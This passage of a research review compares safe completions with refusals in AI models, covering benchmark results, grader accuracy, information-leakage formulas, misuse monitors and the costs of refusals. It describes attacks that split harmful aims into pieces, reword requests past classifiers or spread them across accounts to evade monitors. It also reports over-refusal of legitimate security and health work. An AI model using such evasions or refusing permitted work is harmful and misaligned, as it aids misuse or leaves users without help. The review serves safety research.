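A low triplet score doesn't show which version got unsafe answers, so separate safety rates for each version would give a developer a clearer idea of what to fix. If all six of Model D's failures were on dual-use prompts, it would have answered every clear case safely, and its 40% score would be its safety rate on dual-use prompts. In the tests, about 34% of answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe, so triplet safety could have averaged at most about 66% even if the models had made no other mistakes.

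### How the models performed

GPT-5.4 had the highest mean utility, at 0.56. The average for the 20 models was 0.42, and the lowest score was 0.23.

A perfect model would score below 1.0, because it should not fully satisfy malicious requests. If the best safe answers scored 1 on benign prompts, 0.67 on dual-use prompts and 0.33 on malicious ones, the highest possible mean would be 0.67. These values are guesses, but GPT-5.4's score of 0.56 may be closer to the limit than it looks.

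Worst-case utility averaged 0.44, close to the 0.48 average for dual-use prompts alone, so the benign version of a task seldom scored lowest.

Uppaal and colleagues also found that when a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a task safely, utility was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version. They therefore attribute most of the lost utility to unsafe answers rather than overcautious ones. But the selection effect could also contribute to this small gap, since the tasks on which a model stayed safe may be the ones where a safe answer could be nearly complete.

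Whether an answer was safe also depended on how the dual-use prompt was worded. When models answered five wordings of the same request, the answers were all safe in 53% of cases, all unsafe in 21%, and mixed in 25%. At least one wording therefore led to an unsafe answer in about 47% of cases. A test with a single wording would miss some of these failures, which a user could find by rephrasing the request.

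Some of the mixed results may have come from chance. Uppaal and colleagues ran most of the models at their default temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, so the same prompt could produce a safe answer once and an unsafe one the next. Repeating identical prompts would show how much of the variation comes from chance rather than wording.

Even when every answer was safe, the answers were more useful for some wordings of a question than for others. The gap in utility between the most and least useful safe answers averaged 0.15. It was 0.08 for GPT-5.4 and 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so phrasing affected the usefulness of Claude's answers more.

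### Missing the risk or failing to act on it

A model can give an unsafe answer because it didn't identify the risk, or it can identify the risk and still include the dangerous detail. To distinguish these cases, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers. They asked the model whether each prompt called for an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal.

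The original mistake counted as a detection failure if the model chose an unrestricted answer, and as an execution failure if it chose a constrained answer or a refusal. Both were common. Detection failures were more common in some models, while GPT-5.4 had more execution failures, writing unsafe answers even when it could identify that limits were needed. Models with similar rates of unsafe answers could fail for different reasons.

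Whether a model can detect the risk affects which remedy is likely to work. If it can, it might correct itself by backtracking, or avoid the mistake by planning its answer more carefully. Otherwise, it needs better training on what is dangerous, or a separate monitor.

However, the test may overstate execution failures. Asking a model whether an answer should be constrained hints at a possible problem with the request, which the model may not have considered when it first answered.

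### Checking the graders against people

All these results depend on the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four computer science undergraduates checked its harm scores by scoring 120 answers from Llama-3.3-70B. The table compares the grader's scores, on the 0-to-3 scale, with the students' average. As a baseline, it also shows how far one student's scores typically were from the average of the other three.

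| Prompts | Grader's average error | One student's average error | Grader's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Dual-use | 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| Malicious | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.08 |
| All | 0.38 | 0.36 | −0.29 |

The grader's overall accuracy on harm is close to human level, as Uppaal and colleagues report, but its error is much larger on dual-use prompts, which matter most for safe completions.

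The average error is 0.78 and the bias is −0.71, so underestimates of harm account for about 95% of the total error. If the students were right, the true share of unsafe answers to these prompts is probably above 34%.

On a scale from 1 to 4, the grader also underestimated helpfulness by 0.44 points overall and by 0.61 on benign prompts, so utility scores for benign prompts are probably too low. For dual-use prompts, the two biases work in opposite directions because the grader underrates the helpfulness of safe answers but gives points to some answers that should score 0.

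A researcher who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that was originally developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. Suppose that a grader recognizes a share a of the safe answers and a share b of the unsafe ones. If the true share of safe answers is t, the grader will on average report

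r = t × a + (1 − t) × (1 − b)

Solving for t gives the corrected estimate:

t = (r + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

To estimate a and b, researchers need answers that people have also labelled. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the grader recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, and researchers need about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

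The correction can be badly wrong if the grader's error rates differ between models. In this invented example, the grader usually detects Model E's unsafe answers because they contain explicit steps, but it misses half of Model F's unsafe answers, which are written in general terms.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True share of safe answers | 70% | 60% |
| Safe answers that the grader recognizes | 95% | 95% |
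| Unsafe answers that the grader recognizes | 90% | 50% |
| Reported share of safe answers | 69.5% | 77% |
| Corrected with Model E's error rates | 70% | 79% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 70% | 60% |

The grader ranks the less safe model higher, and correcting both scores with Model E's error rates makes the mistake slightly worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a similar reversal in a test with biology questions, where a shared correction ranked the less accurate of two models higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking the grader's accuracy on each model separately before applying a shared correction.

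This problem could easily affect comparisons between safe-completion and refusal training, because the two methods produce different styles of answer. The human check in *OpenSafeIntent* covered only one model's answers, so it can't show whether the grader was equally accurate on the other 19.

### When graders disagree

Using several AI graders helps only if they apply the same standard. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' grades of the same answers. The models judged overt harms such as violence more consistently than advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 stood out by rating most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give it. This looks like a policy disagreement that a shared written standard might resolve.

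High agreement between safety verdicts can be misleading. When the model Command-A graded translations of the same advice, its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time. But it rated nearly everything safe, so its verdicts would have matched almost as often by chance. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, it scored only 0.09, where 1 is perfect.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) describes stronger checks. Its main grader came from a company whose models were not in the test, and a second grader from another company rescored 250 answers. A person also labelled 185 answers, deliberately chosen to include a large share of unsafe ones, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Agreement beyond chance on unsafe answers was 0.86.

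*OpenSafeIntent* does not separate the models being tested from those that write the prompts and grade the answers. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and ranked first in mean utility, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded its own answers and tied for second. Both models may deserve their positions, but a different prompt writer and grader would make the ranking more convincing.

### Testing safe completions in health

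*Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on health questions. It contains 31,920 prompts that are supposed to be harmless but look risky, in categories such as self-harm, drug abuse and medical misinformation.

Of the roughly 1,000 hardest prompts, GPT-5 refused 66.8%, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 50.1% and Qwen-Max refused 0.1%. The hard set contains only prompts that at least ten of the 30 models refused, so the average refusal rate, about 42%, could not have been below 33%. These figures are useful for comparing models but overstate how often the models refuse ordinary health questions.

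Some of the refusals may also have been correct, because a harmful request is still harmful if it is reworded but keeps its intention. Zhang, Huang and colleagues created the prompts by having another model, Kimi K2, rewrite 2,306 harmful requests. They instructed it to avoid wording that could trigger moderation systems but to keep the original intention.

The researchers then kept only the rewritten prompts that at least four of seven safety classifiers labelled harmless. This is weak protection against prompts written to get past such classifiers. Human reviewers checked only the categories of 196 original requests, not whether the rewritten ones were benign. One prompt that 15 models refused is about how to make the colours in skin images support an "illusory" diagnosis, which sounds like a request to fake medical evidence.

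The benchmark also measures safe completion. Grok-4 grades responses on a helpfulness scale based on OpenAI's, and a response counts as a safe completion if it at least partly answers the question. Qwen-Max met this standard on about 70% of the hard prompts and refused almost none, but it was also less likely than the GPT models to reject openly harmful requests.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe GPT-5 as having high rates of both refusal and safe completion. If no response could count as both, its safe completion rate would be at most 33.2%. They identified refusals by searching for keywords, so they probably counted some useful answers as refusals because the answers contained an apology.

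### Testing safe completions with images

*DUAL-Bench*, by Ren and colleagues, tests how a model responds to an image of a written request when asked to "Describe the image." If the request is harmful, the model should describe the image, warn about the content and avoid spreading it. The benchmark has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless counterparts. Each appears in an original image and five variations, such as a rotated version or a Chinese translation, making 14,400 images in total.

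None of the 18 models did well. GPT-5-Nano had the highest safe completion rate, at 12.9%. GPT-5's rate was 2.2%, and it gave a direct answer for 97.2% of the harmful images.

These results are probably less bad than they look, because a direct answer here means describing the image without a warning, not carrying out the request written in it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a dangerous question is much less harmful than answering it.

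The grading procedure may also miss some safe completions. Graders first sorted the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, then looked for safe completions only among the indirect refusals. A response that described the image and added a warning could easily have counted as a direct answer, and nobody would then have checked whether it was a safe completion. The graders agreed very well, but they all followed the same procedure, so their agreement doesn't rule out this error.

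### What the benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks rely on prompts that language models wrote or rewrote. This lets researchers publish the prompts and control how they differ, but real users ask messier questions and give more context. Yuan and colleagues used ChatGPT traffic, which is more realistic but harder for outsiders to check.

Few of the human graders were experts in the subjects they judged. A computer science student can recognize an explicit recipe for something dangerous, but may not know whether a general remark about a toxin would help someone who already has the basics. Non-experts also can't always tell whether a cautious answer left out something the user needed.

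Omissions can be dangerous in medicine. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what a medical answer leaves out, because ordinary safety benchmarks score only what it contains. It cites a study of 31 models on 100 real specialist consultation cases, in which omissions made up 76.6% of clinical errors. A safe completion leaves things out on purpose, so a low harm score from a grader that ignores omissions is not enough to show that the answer is safe for the user.

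The benchmarks also test only one response at a time. When GPT-5 declines a request and offers to draft a checklist, a grader can reward the offer without knowing whether the checklist would be safe or useful. These tests also cannot measure how much a user could learn by combining several answers that each look safe.

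## How partial answers leak hazardous information

An answer can pass a safety check and still leak hazardous information. The question about car thieves illustrates four ways this can happen.

| How the information gets out | Example | Why a check may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe detail inside one answer | A general overview includes working instructions for one type of lock | A warning or apology surrounds the detail |
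| Text shown before a correction | The user reads those instructions before the software deletes them | The final answer no longer contains them |
| A safe-looking answer that narrows the search | The answer names the exact part that thieves attack, without giving any steps | It contains no instructions |
| Harmless answers that add up | Separate answers cover the lock, the alarm and the tracker | Each answer is harmless by itself |

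### Refusals and warnings that contain the harmful part

A response can refuse a request and still leak information. With ALTSTEER, most of Llama's leaking responses also contained a refusal. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports a more literal case, in which models had access to a protected value they were supposed to keep from the user. In 895 adversarial trials, the final answer revealed the value 52 times, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted the value while declining to share it.

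Warnings can also make an answer look safer than it is. *RefusalBench* (2026) found nine models that refused fewer than half of its dual-use biology prompts and gave partial help on at least 10% of them. That help ranged from a harmless redirection to a complete protocol with a disclaimer. A benchmark that counts both as "partial compliance" is a poor measure of safety.

### Leaks from tasks that an agent does not finish

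An agent's message or calendar entry can reach other people even if the agent never completes its task, just as a user can read text before the software deletes it.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested 15 computer-use agents, which operate programs such as calendars and messaging apps for a user. In each of 117 scenarios, the agent had to share certain items and leave out private ones stored alongside them. For example, an agent asked for a status update might have to use a to-do list that also mentions a medical appointment. They counted a task as unfinished if the agent's output lacked anything it was supposed to include.

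| | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished tasks, share of all scenarios | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Unfinished tasks with a leak, share of all scenarios | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| Share of unfinished tasks that leaked | 39% | 9% |
| Share of all leaks that came from unfinished tasks | 36% | 27% |

The last two rows are derived from the paper's figures. The two agents would look almost identical if judged only by how many tasks they finished. Checking for leaks only in finished tasks would miss more than a third of Kimi's leaks and more than a quarter of GPT-5.4's. In a separate test with a working interface, one agent exposed medical information through a calendar action that failed.

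These rates are not estimates for everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych searched for scenarios that provoke leaks. Private data also differs from dangerous knowledge as a hazard, because the harm depends on who receives it.

They also tried having a separate model redact each message before it went out. Across three agents, this cut leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of finished tasks fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter didn't know the task and removed items the recipient needed. At least for this kind of leak, it worked much better to instruct the agents to select what suited the task or the recipient. These instructions reduced leakage to between 12.5% and 15.4% and raised the share of finished tasks by 16 to 23 percentage points.

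### Safe-looking answers that narrow the search

Suppose someone with a harmful aim has 1,000 possible approaches to try, and each takes a day. An answer that narrows the list to ten, even without giving instructions, could save them 990 days.

*WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) uses a grading rule that covers partial answers. A response fails if it leaves a harmful actor measurably closer to their goal, even if it adds "use responsibly". An incomplete response can fail, for example, by naming a chemical, a software flaw or a method precisely enough to narrow the actor's search substantially.

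In clear cases, this rule should give the same results as OpenAI's policy, which allows overviews of commonly known methods. Instructions for defeating a lock would fail both standards, and the remark that thieves look for unlocked cars would probably pass both. The results could differ for an answer that names only the weak component in a particular car model. That answer would fail WildSEEK's rule, but under OpenAI's policy the result might depend on how widely known the weakness is.

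One of WildSEEK's examples shows how hard it is to separate a safe overview from hazardous detail. A user who says they are starting a job in counterfeit prevention asks how counterfeits are generally made. Although labeled a general overview, the response distinguishes crude forgeries from better ones and mentions materials and techniques for each. These details could help a novice forger about as much as a trainee investigator.

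The strict rule is hard to apply because almost any informative answer could move someone slightly closer to a harmful goal. The rubric therefore also passes responses that stay at a conceptual, analytical or defensive level. But a conceptual answer can still reveal where to look, as Uppaal and colleagues found with high-level answers. The main text of *WILDSEEK* describes a looser test, under which a response is safe if it contains no working exploit code, step-by-step instructions for illegal acts or similarly usable material. An answer that only narrows the search would pass that test but fail the rubric.

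GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed the dual-use criterion in 4.59% of cases on average. This low figure doesn't show that the models handle dual-use requests well, because Ceron and colleagues used real questions about subjects such as health, money and religion, most of which presumably had no harmful use. The automatic judge also disagreed with human labels on about one in ten of 33 dual-use examples, so its mistakes could account for much of such a small failure rate.

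### Measuring what someone learns

A rule that judges each answer separately cannot catch harmless answers that together reveal hazardous information. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures what a person with a harmful aim learns from the answers, rather than whether each answer is permitted.

They take a question whose correct answer the person should not learn. Let p_before be the probability the person assigns to the correct answer before using the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

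p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

For someone guessing among four possible answers with no relevant knowledge, p_before is 0.25. If the model's help raises the probability to 0.60, the leakage is 0.60 × ln(2.4), or 0.53. If it raises the probability only to 0.30, the leakage is 0.30 × ln(1.2), or 0.05.

The logarithm alone would be the same for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 as for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, because both are ninefold. Multiplying it by p_after gives 0.02 for the small rise and 1.98 for the large one. Becoming confident in a wrong answer does not count as leakage.

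The formula also shows how a limit on each answer can fail. Suppose four answers raise the probability from 0.25 to 0.60 in steps:

| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| All four together | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

A limit of 0.15 per answer would let all four through. Even the sum of the separate scores is only 0.39, because the formula weights the whole increase by the final probability.

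In tests on biology and chemistry questions, Glukhov and colleagues found that individually acceptable answers could together leak more than attempts to force out a forbidden one. Another language model, whose probabilities are easy to read, stood in for the person seeking the information. Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also very different from being able to cause harm, so the tests measure knowledge better than danger.

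### Why limiting leakage costs usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues prove that a guaranteed limit on leakage makes a model less useful. Suppose a developer wants the expected leakage from one answer to stay below ε, whatever the person asks and already knows. Let L be the largest expected leakage that any question could cause. If L is greater than ε, the developer can return the model's real answer with probability

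t = ε / L

and an empty reply the rest of the time. Expected leakage is then at most t × L, which equals ε. But legitimate users also get the real answer only a fraction t of the time. If L is 0.5 and ε is 0.05, nine out of ten replies are empty.

Repeated questions weaken the guarantee. In the simplest case, k answers can leak up to k × ε, and the limit is higher if the answers depend on each other in certain ways. Someone who starts at 0.25 can never gain more than log(4), or 1.39, so a limit of 0.05 per answer guarantees nothing after 28 questions. To keep the total below 0.05 over ten questions, the developer could return the real answer only 1% of the time.

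This result assumes that the replacement replies leak nothing and that legitimate users get nothing from them. The second assumption may not hold for safe completions. If a safe completion were worth half as much as the real answer, average usefulness in the example would be 55%, not 10%. But a reply that tells a legitimate user something useful is also more likely to leak hazardous information.

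A more general theorem covers any method of limiting leakage, and does not assume that safe replies are useless. It says that a legitimate user can learn at most ε plus two other amounts:

- how much someone who knew the answer to the harmful question would still not know about the user's question
- how much the reply teaches a malicious person about permissible conclusions

The harmful question that makes this total smallest sets the limit. A driver locked out of their car may want exactly the same fact as a thief, and then the driver can learn little that the thief can't. Someone choosing a car alarm wants different information, so the limit may hardly affect them.

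Withholding information therefore hurts legitimate users mainly when they need the same facts as malicious users. The agents that Goel and Gurevych tested could leak less and finish more tasks at the same time because the items they had to share were separate from the items they had to withhold.

### Harmful aims that the model has to piece together

Sometimes a single request contains all the pieces, and the model combines them. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models on requests whose harmful aim becomes clear only when the model connects separate parts of the input. For comparison, they also tested requests that stated the same aims outright.

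| Length of surrounding text | Safe responses, aim stated outright | Safe responses, aim in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52–60% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 40–45% |

The ranges cover three ways of dividing the aim. A response counted as unsafe only if the judge scored it 5 out of 5 for harm. An answer that provided most of the harmful content could therefore have counted as safe, so these figures probably understate leakage.

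The models did not fail because the puzzle was too hard. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b worked out harmless aims in 95% to 100% of comparable tests. Letting it reason for longer made it much safer when the aim was harmful:

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Did not recognize the harm | Warned about the harm, then complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
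| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

The share of unsafe responses that included a warning rose from 22% at low reasoning effort to 43% at high effort. Longer reasoning seems to have improved the model's ability to detect harm more than its ability to respond safely.

Extra safety training had a major drawback. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were safe whenever the aim of the request was explicit.

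| Version | Unsafe responses, aim in pieces | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 18% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 45% | 36.4% |

STAR-1 refused more than a third of harmless prompts but still fulfilled nearly half of the harmful aims it had to piece together. A model that refuses often still needs to work out what a request is for.

Training a model to judge its own answer might help, because the harm is plain in the answer even when it is hidden in the request. GPT-5.2, whose safety approach is largely the same as GPT-5's, was safe in 75% to 82% of the tests with 64,000 tokens, far above average. But it differs from the other models in many ways, so this is only weak evidence that such training helps.

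### Whether safe completions add up to more than refusals

Safe completions might leak more than refusals over a series of questions, because each one gives the user something. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They selected 50 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity that weaker models usually got wrong and safety-trained models refused to answer. They then compared asking each question directly with two versions, one older and one newer, of an approach that combines the answers to several harmless-looking questions.

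| Model | Safety training | Correct when asked directly | Correct after several questions, older and newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Refusals | 31.3% | 52.0% and 68.8% |
| GPT-5 | Safe completions | 1.3% | 45.3% and 50.6% |

GPT-5 leaked less information in total, but its lead over o3 shrank from 30 percentage points to between 7 and 18. If it had been tested only with the direct questions, GPT-5 would have looked almost perfectly safe.

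Like other comparisons of o3 and GPT-5, this one can't isolate the effect of safety training. It may also be weak evidence about safe completions. GPT-5 answered about 48% of the smaller questions, and both kinds of training teach a model to directly answer questions that look harmless. The two methods should differ most on borderline questions, where one model might refuse and the other give an overview.

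Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment comparing how much hazardous information safe completions and refusals leak over a series of related questions. Yuan and colleagues graded each answer separately. Researchers could put the same series of questions to both models in that study's controlled pair and measure how much a reader learns from each. The result is hard to predict, because a refusal-trained model that declined seven of ten borderline questions and answered three in full might leak more or less than a model that gave ten careful overviews.

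### Public information and revealing refusals

Leakage matters less if the person could easily have found the information elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that web searches and open models without safeguards were enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests, so they built harder ones. Glukhov and colleagues' formula accounts for what the person could already find through p_before. If a person could have reached 0.55 with a search engine, a model that takes them to 0.60 leaks about 0.05, compared with 0.53 if p_before is set to a blind guess.

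A model can save someone the work of finding, selecting and connecting public facts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues cite the man who set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Refusing that question in general would be absurd and would have kept nothing secret.

Refusals can also leak information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) found that one model's pattern of refusing indicated whether a guess matched a secret it was protecting. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), a model that correctly refuses to reveal a secret can still leak some information about it through its harmless outputs. The empty replies in Glukhov and colleagues' proof avoid the problem with refusals because they appear at random, whereas a real model's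 refusals depend on the content.

Both studies concern secrets in the model's input, such as a password. A refusal to discuss a dangerous technique probably reveals much less, perhaps only that the model treats the subject as dangerous. The studies weaken the case for treating refusals as perfectly safe, but they don't show that refusals are as risky as partial answers.

### Monitoring a series of requests

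A monitor is more likely to detect danger that comes from a combination of answers when it can see those answers together. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors given only the latest message with monitors given the conversation so far. On harmful tasks split into smaller requests, including the conversation helped all nine models tested both ways.

Leaks are harder to detect when a user spreads requests over several conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested a monitor that keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. They measured the probability that it would rank a harmful case above a harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the monitor, this probability rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for a user's history. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Users who anticipate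 the monitor can still weaken it, and it works only if the provider can tell that the requests come from the same person.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to misuse spread over many accounts. The system groups similar requests from different users, and a language model examines a group only when enough suspicion has built up. In simulated traffic, it caught cyberattacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor and added negligible delay to about 99% of requests. Its advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

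Early detection helps more against some threats than others. A cyberattack takes many steps, so stopping it halfway can prevent most of the damage. But when the hazard is knowledge, the person keeps whatever they learned before they were detected. A provider that relies on monitoring for dangerous biology would therefore still need strict limits on the few most dangerous answers.

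## Choosing between redirection and refusal

Strict limits turn away people who have good reasons to ask. Whoever sets the limits has to weigh what those people lose against how much a partial answer might help someone dangerous.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

The loss is easy to see in computer security, where defenders have to ask about attackers' techniques. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, and the rate was much higher for some of the most important work.

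| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak points) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Explaining the purpose of a request didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. When Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave out the authorization, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Part of that drop could be chance, since a refused request may succeed on a second attempt unchanged.

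The models date from 2024, so current rates may differ. Campbell and colleagues also counted generic guidance without actionable details as a refusal, so some of the 12.2% may have been high-level answers like those a safe completion gives. Such answers are of little use to a defender who needs an exact setting during an attack. A provider could help more by verifying the defender's role outside the conversation, where an attacker can't simply claim it.

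Refusals cause a different problem in emotional conversations. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users who defended bad behaviour over several turns. Some chatbots answered each new argument with the same refusal, word for word. Deng and colleagues call this an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or leaves and the risk remains. They recommend following a refusal by acknowledging the user's view and suggesting a constructive next step.

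A softer reply can fail too. In one of the study's examples, the chatbot tries to be understanding and agrees that the harm "may not matter much". The study used simulated users, so it can't show how either kind of reply affects real people.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 32 people who use chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint. Most of the examples came from online complaints, so typical refusals may be less harmful than these.

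Interviews with 16 of the participants gave a less neutral picture. Several users described refusals as a sudden loss of support, which fits the argument in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) that an abrupt refusal can harm someone in distress. But one user, who had been angry when ChatGPT suggested seeking help, later thought it had been right. Another preferred hard refusals to gentle changes of subject, because a refusal at least made clear what was happening.

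### How users rate partial answers

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison. In the study, 480 people received questions to ask a chatbot, each with an assigned benign or malicious motive, and rated the responses from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the study's regression results.

| Response | Helpfulness | Transparency | Frustration |
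|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial answers closed about 61% of the gap in helpfulness between a direct refusal and a full answer, while refusals that offered an alternative closed only 24%. Users seem to value getting part of what they asked for much more than being offered something else, which supports distinguishing safe completions from refusals with redirection.

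Participants rated partial answers at least as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, even though Zheng and colleagues designed the partial answers to be vague and never to mention that anything was missing. Users apparently don't notice this kind of omission, so developers can't rely on user complaints to reveal it.

Partial answers also appealed to participants with a malicious motive. Compared with a direct refusal, they raised helpfulness ratings by about 2.5 points for participants with a benign motive and 2.0 points for those with a malicious one. The participants were only role-playing these motives, and the researchers had screened every response for harmful content, so the study measures how appealing partial answers are but not how much harmful information they leak.

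Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of benefit. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 participants preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. The experiment did not involve safety refusals. Some participants saw refusals with no reason, while others saw refusals that cited insufficient or conflicting information. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5 when 2 of 18 responses were refusals, but made no significant difference when 4 of 18 were. Better wording may therefore do little to raise satisfaction with a model that refuses too often.

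### A simple rule

Suppose that a share q of the people who send a certain kind of request are malicious. The benefit of one fully useful answer to a legitimate user serves as the unit for everything else. A developer should then redirect, meaning give safe help instead of refusing, if

(1 − q) × gain > q × extra leakage × harm

The gain is how much more a legitimate user benefits from redirection than from refusal. Extra leakage is how much redirection raises the probability that a malicious user gets hazardous information, and harm is the expected damage from one such leak.

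For example, if q is 0.1, the gain is 0.5 and the extra leakage is 0.11, the left side is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.11 × harm = 0.011 × harm. Redirection is then better than refusal only if the harm from one leak is less than the benefit of about 41 fully useful answers.

These inputs are not estimates for any real product. The value of q is invented. The gain lies between the 24% and 61% from the user study, and the leakage is close to the increase that Kwon and colleagues measured when they steered Llama with ALTSTEER. In Qwen, the same method increased leakage by only 1.7 percentage points. The table shows the most harm one leak could do before refusal becomes the better choice, with the gain held at 0.5.

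| Share of malicious users | Limit on harm, extra leakage 0.11 | Limit on harm, extra leakage 0.017 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,500 useful answers | 29,000 useful answers |
| 1% | 450 | 2,900 |
| 10% | 41 | 265 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 29 |

Redirection should usually be acceptable for petty wrongdoing. A response that makes it slightly easier to sneak into a cinema does little damage, and most people who ask how to do it probably never try.

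Redirection can leak less harmful information than refusal training, because a model trained to refuse sometimes answers a dangerous request in full. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer. If those safer answers also leak less, redirection is better for those prompts no matter how severe the potential harm.

Catastrophic harms change the answer. Suppose one leak about a biological weapon would do as much harm as ten million useful answers do good. With q at 0.1 and the gain at 0.5, redirection is better than refusal only if extra leakage is below one in 2.2 million malicious requests. To establish this with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test about 6.7 million such requests without finding a single leak. Testing on that scale is unrealistic, so the developer should choose refusal.

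A model only has to refuse the dangerous details. It can still explain how vaccines work, because little in the explanation would help an attacker.

### Where the rule fails

Nobody knows q for most requests, yet raising it from 1% to 10% cuts the acceptable harm by a factor of eleven. Some of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to ask what a user meant before refusing. Asking would help honest users who had expressed themselves badly, but malicious users could lie about what they meant.

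Attackers also adapt by rewording their requests. If each attempt has an independent 11% chance of producing a leak, someone who tries ten wordings gets at least one leak 69% of the time. The limit on harm in the example then falls from 41 useful answers to about 6.5. A more generous policy may attract more malicious users, which would raise q.

The rule treats each answer separately, so it misses harm that builds up across several answers that each look safe. It also lets many small benefits outweigh a serious injury to someone who never used the chatbot. A developer may reasonably reject that trade-off even when the total benefit is greater than the harm.

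### When a firm stop works better

Sometimes the requested content has no safe version. *SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) studies coding tasks that call for harmful text as filler data, such as samples for testing a toxicity filter. Models often write the text because the task would otherwise remain unfinished.

SafeRedirect is a short addition to the system prompt that tells the model to let tasks of this kind fail, write "Refused." and leave the empty fields as they are. Pan and colleagues compared it with a general instruction to check requests for harm, with 2,100 trials per setting. The table shows the share of trials with unsafe output for five of the seven models and the average for all seven.

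| Model | No added instruction | General safety instruction | SafeRedirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 90.7% | 91.3% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.7% | 54.0% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% | 17.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 69.3% | 59.3% | 26.7% |
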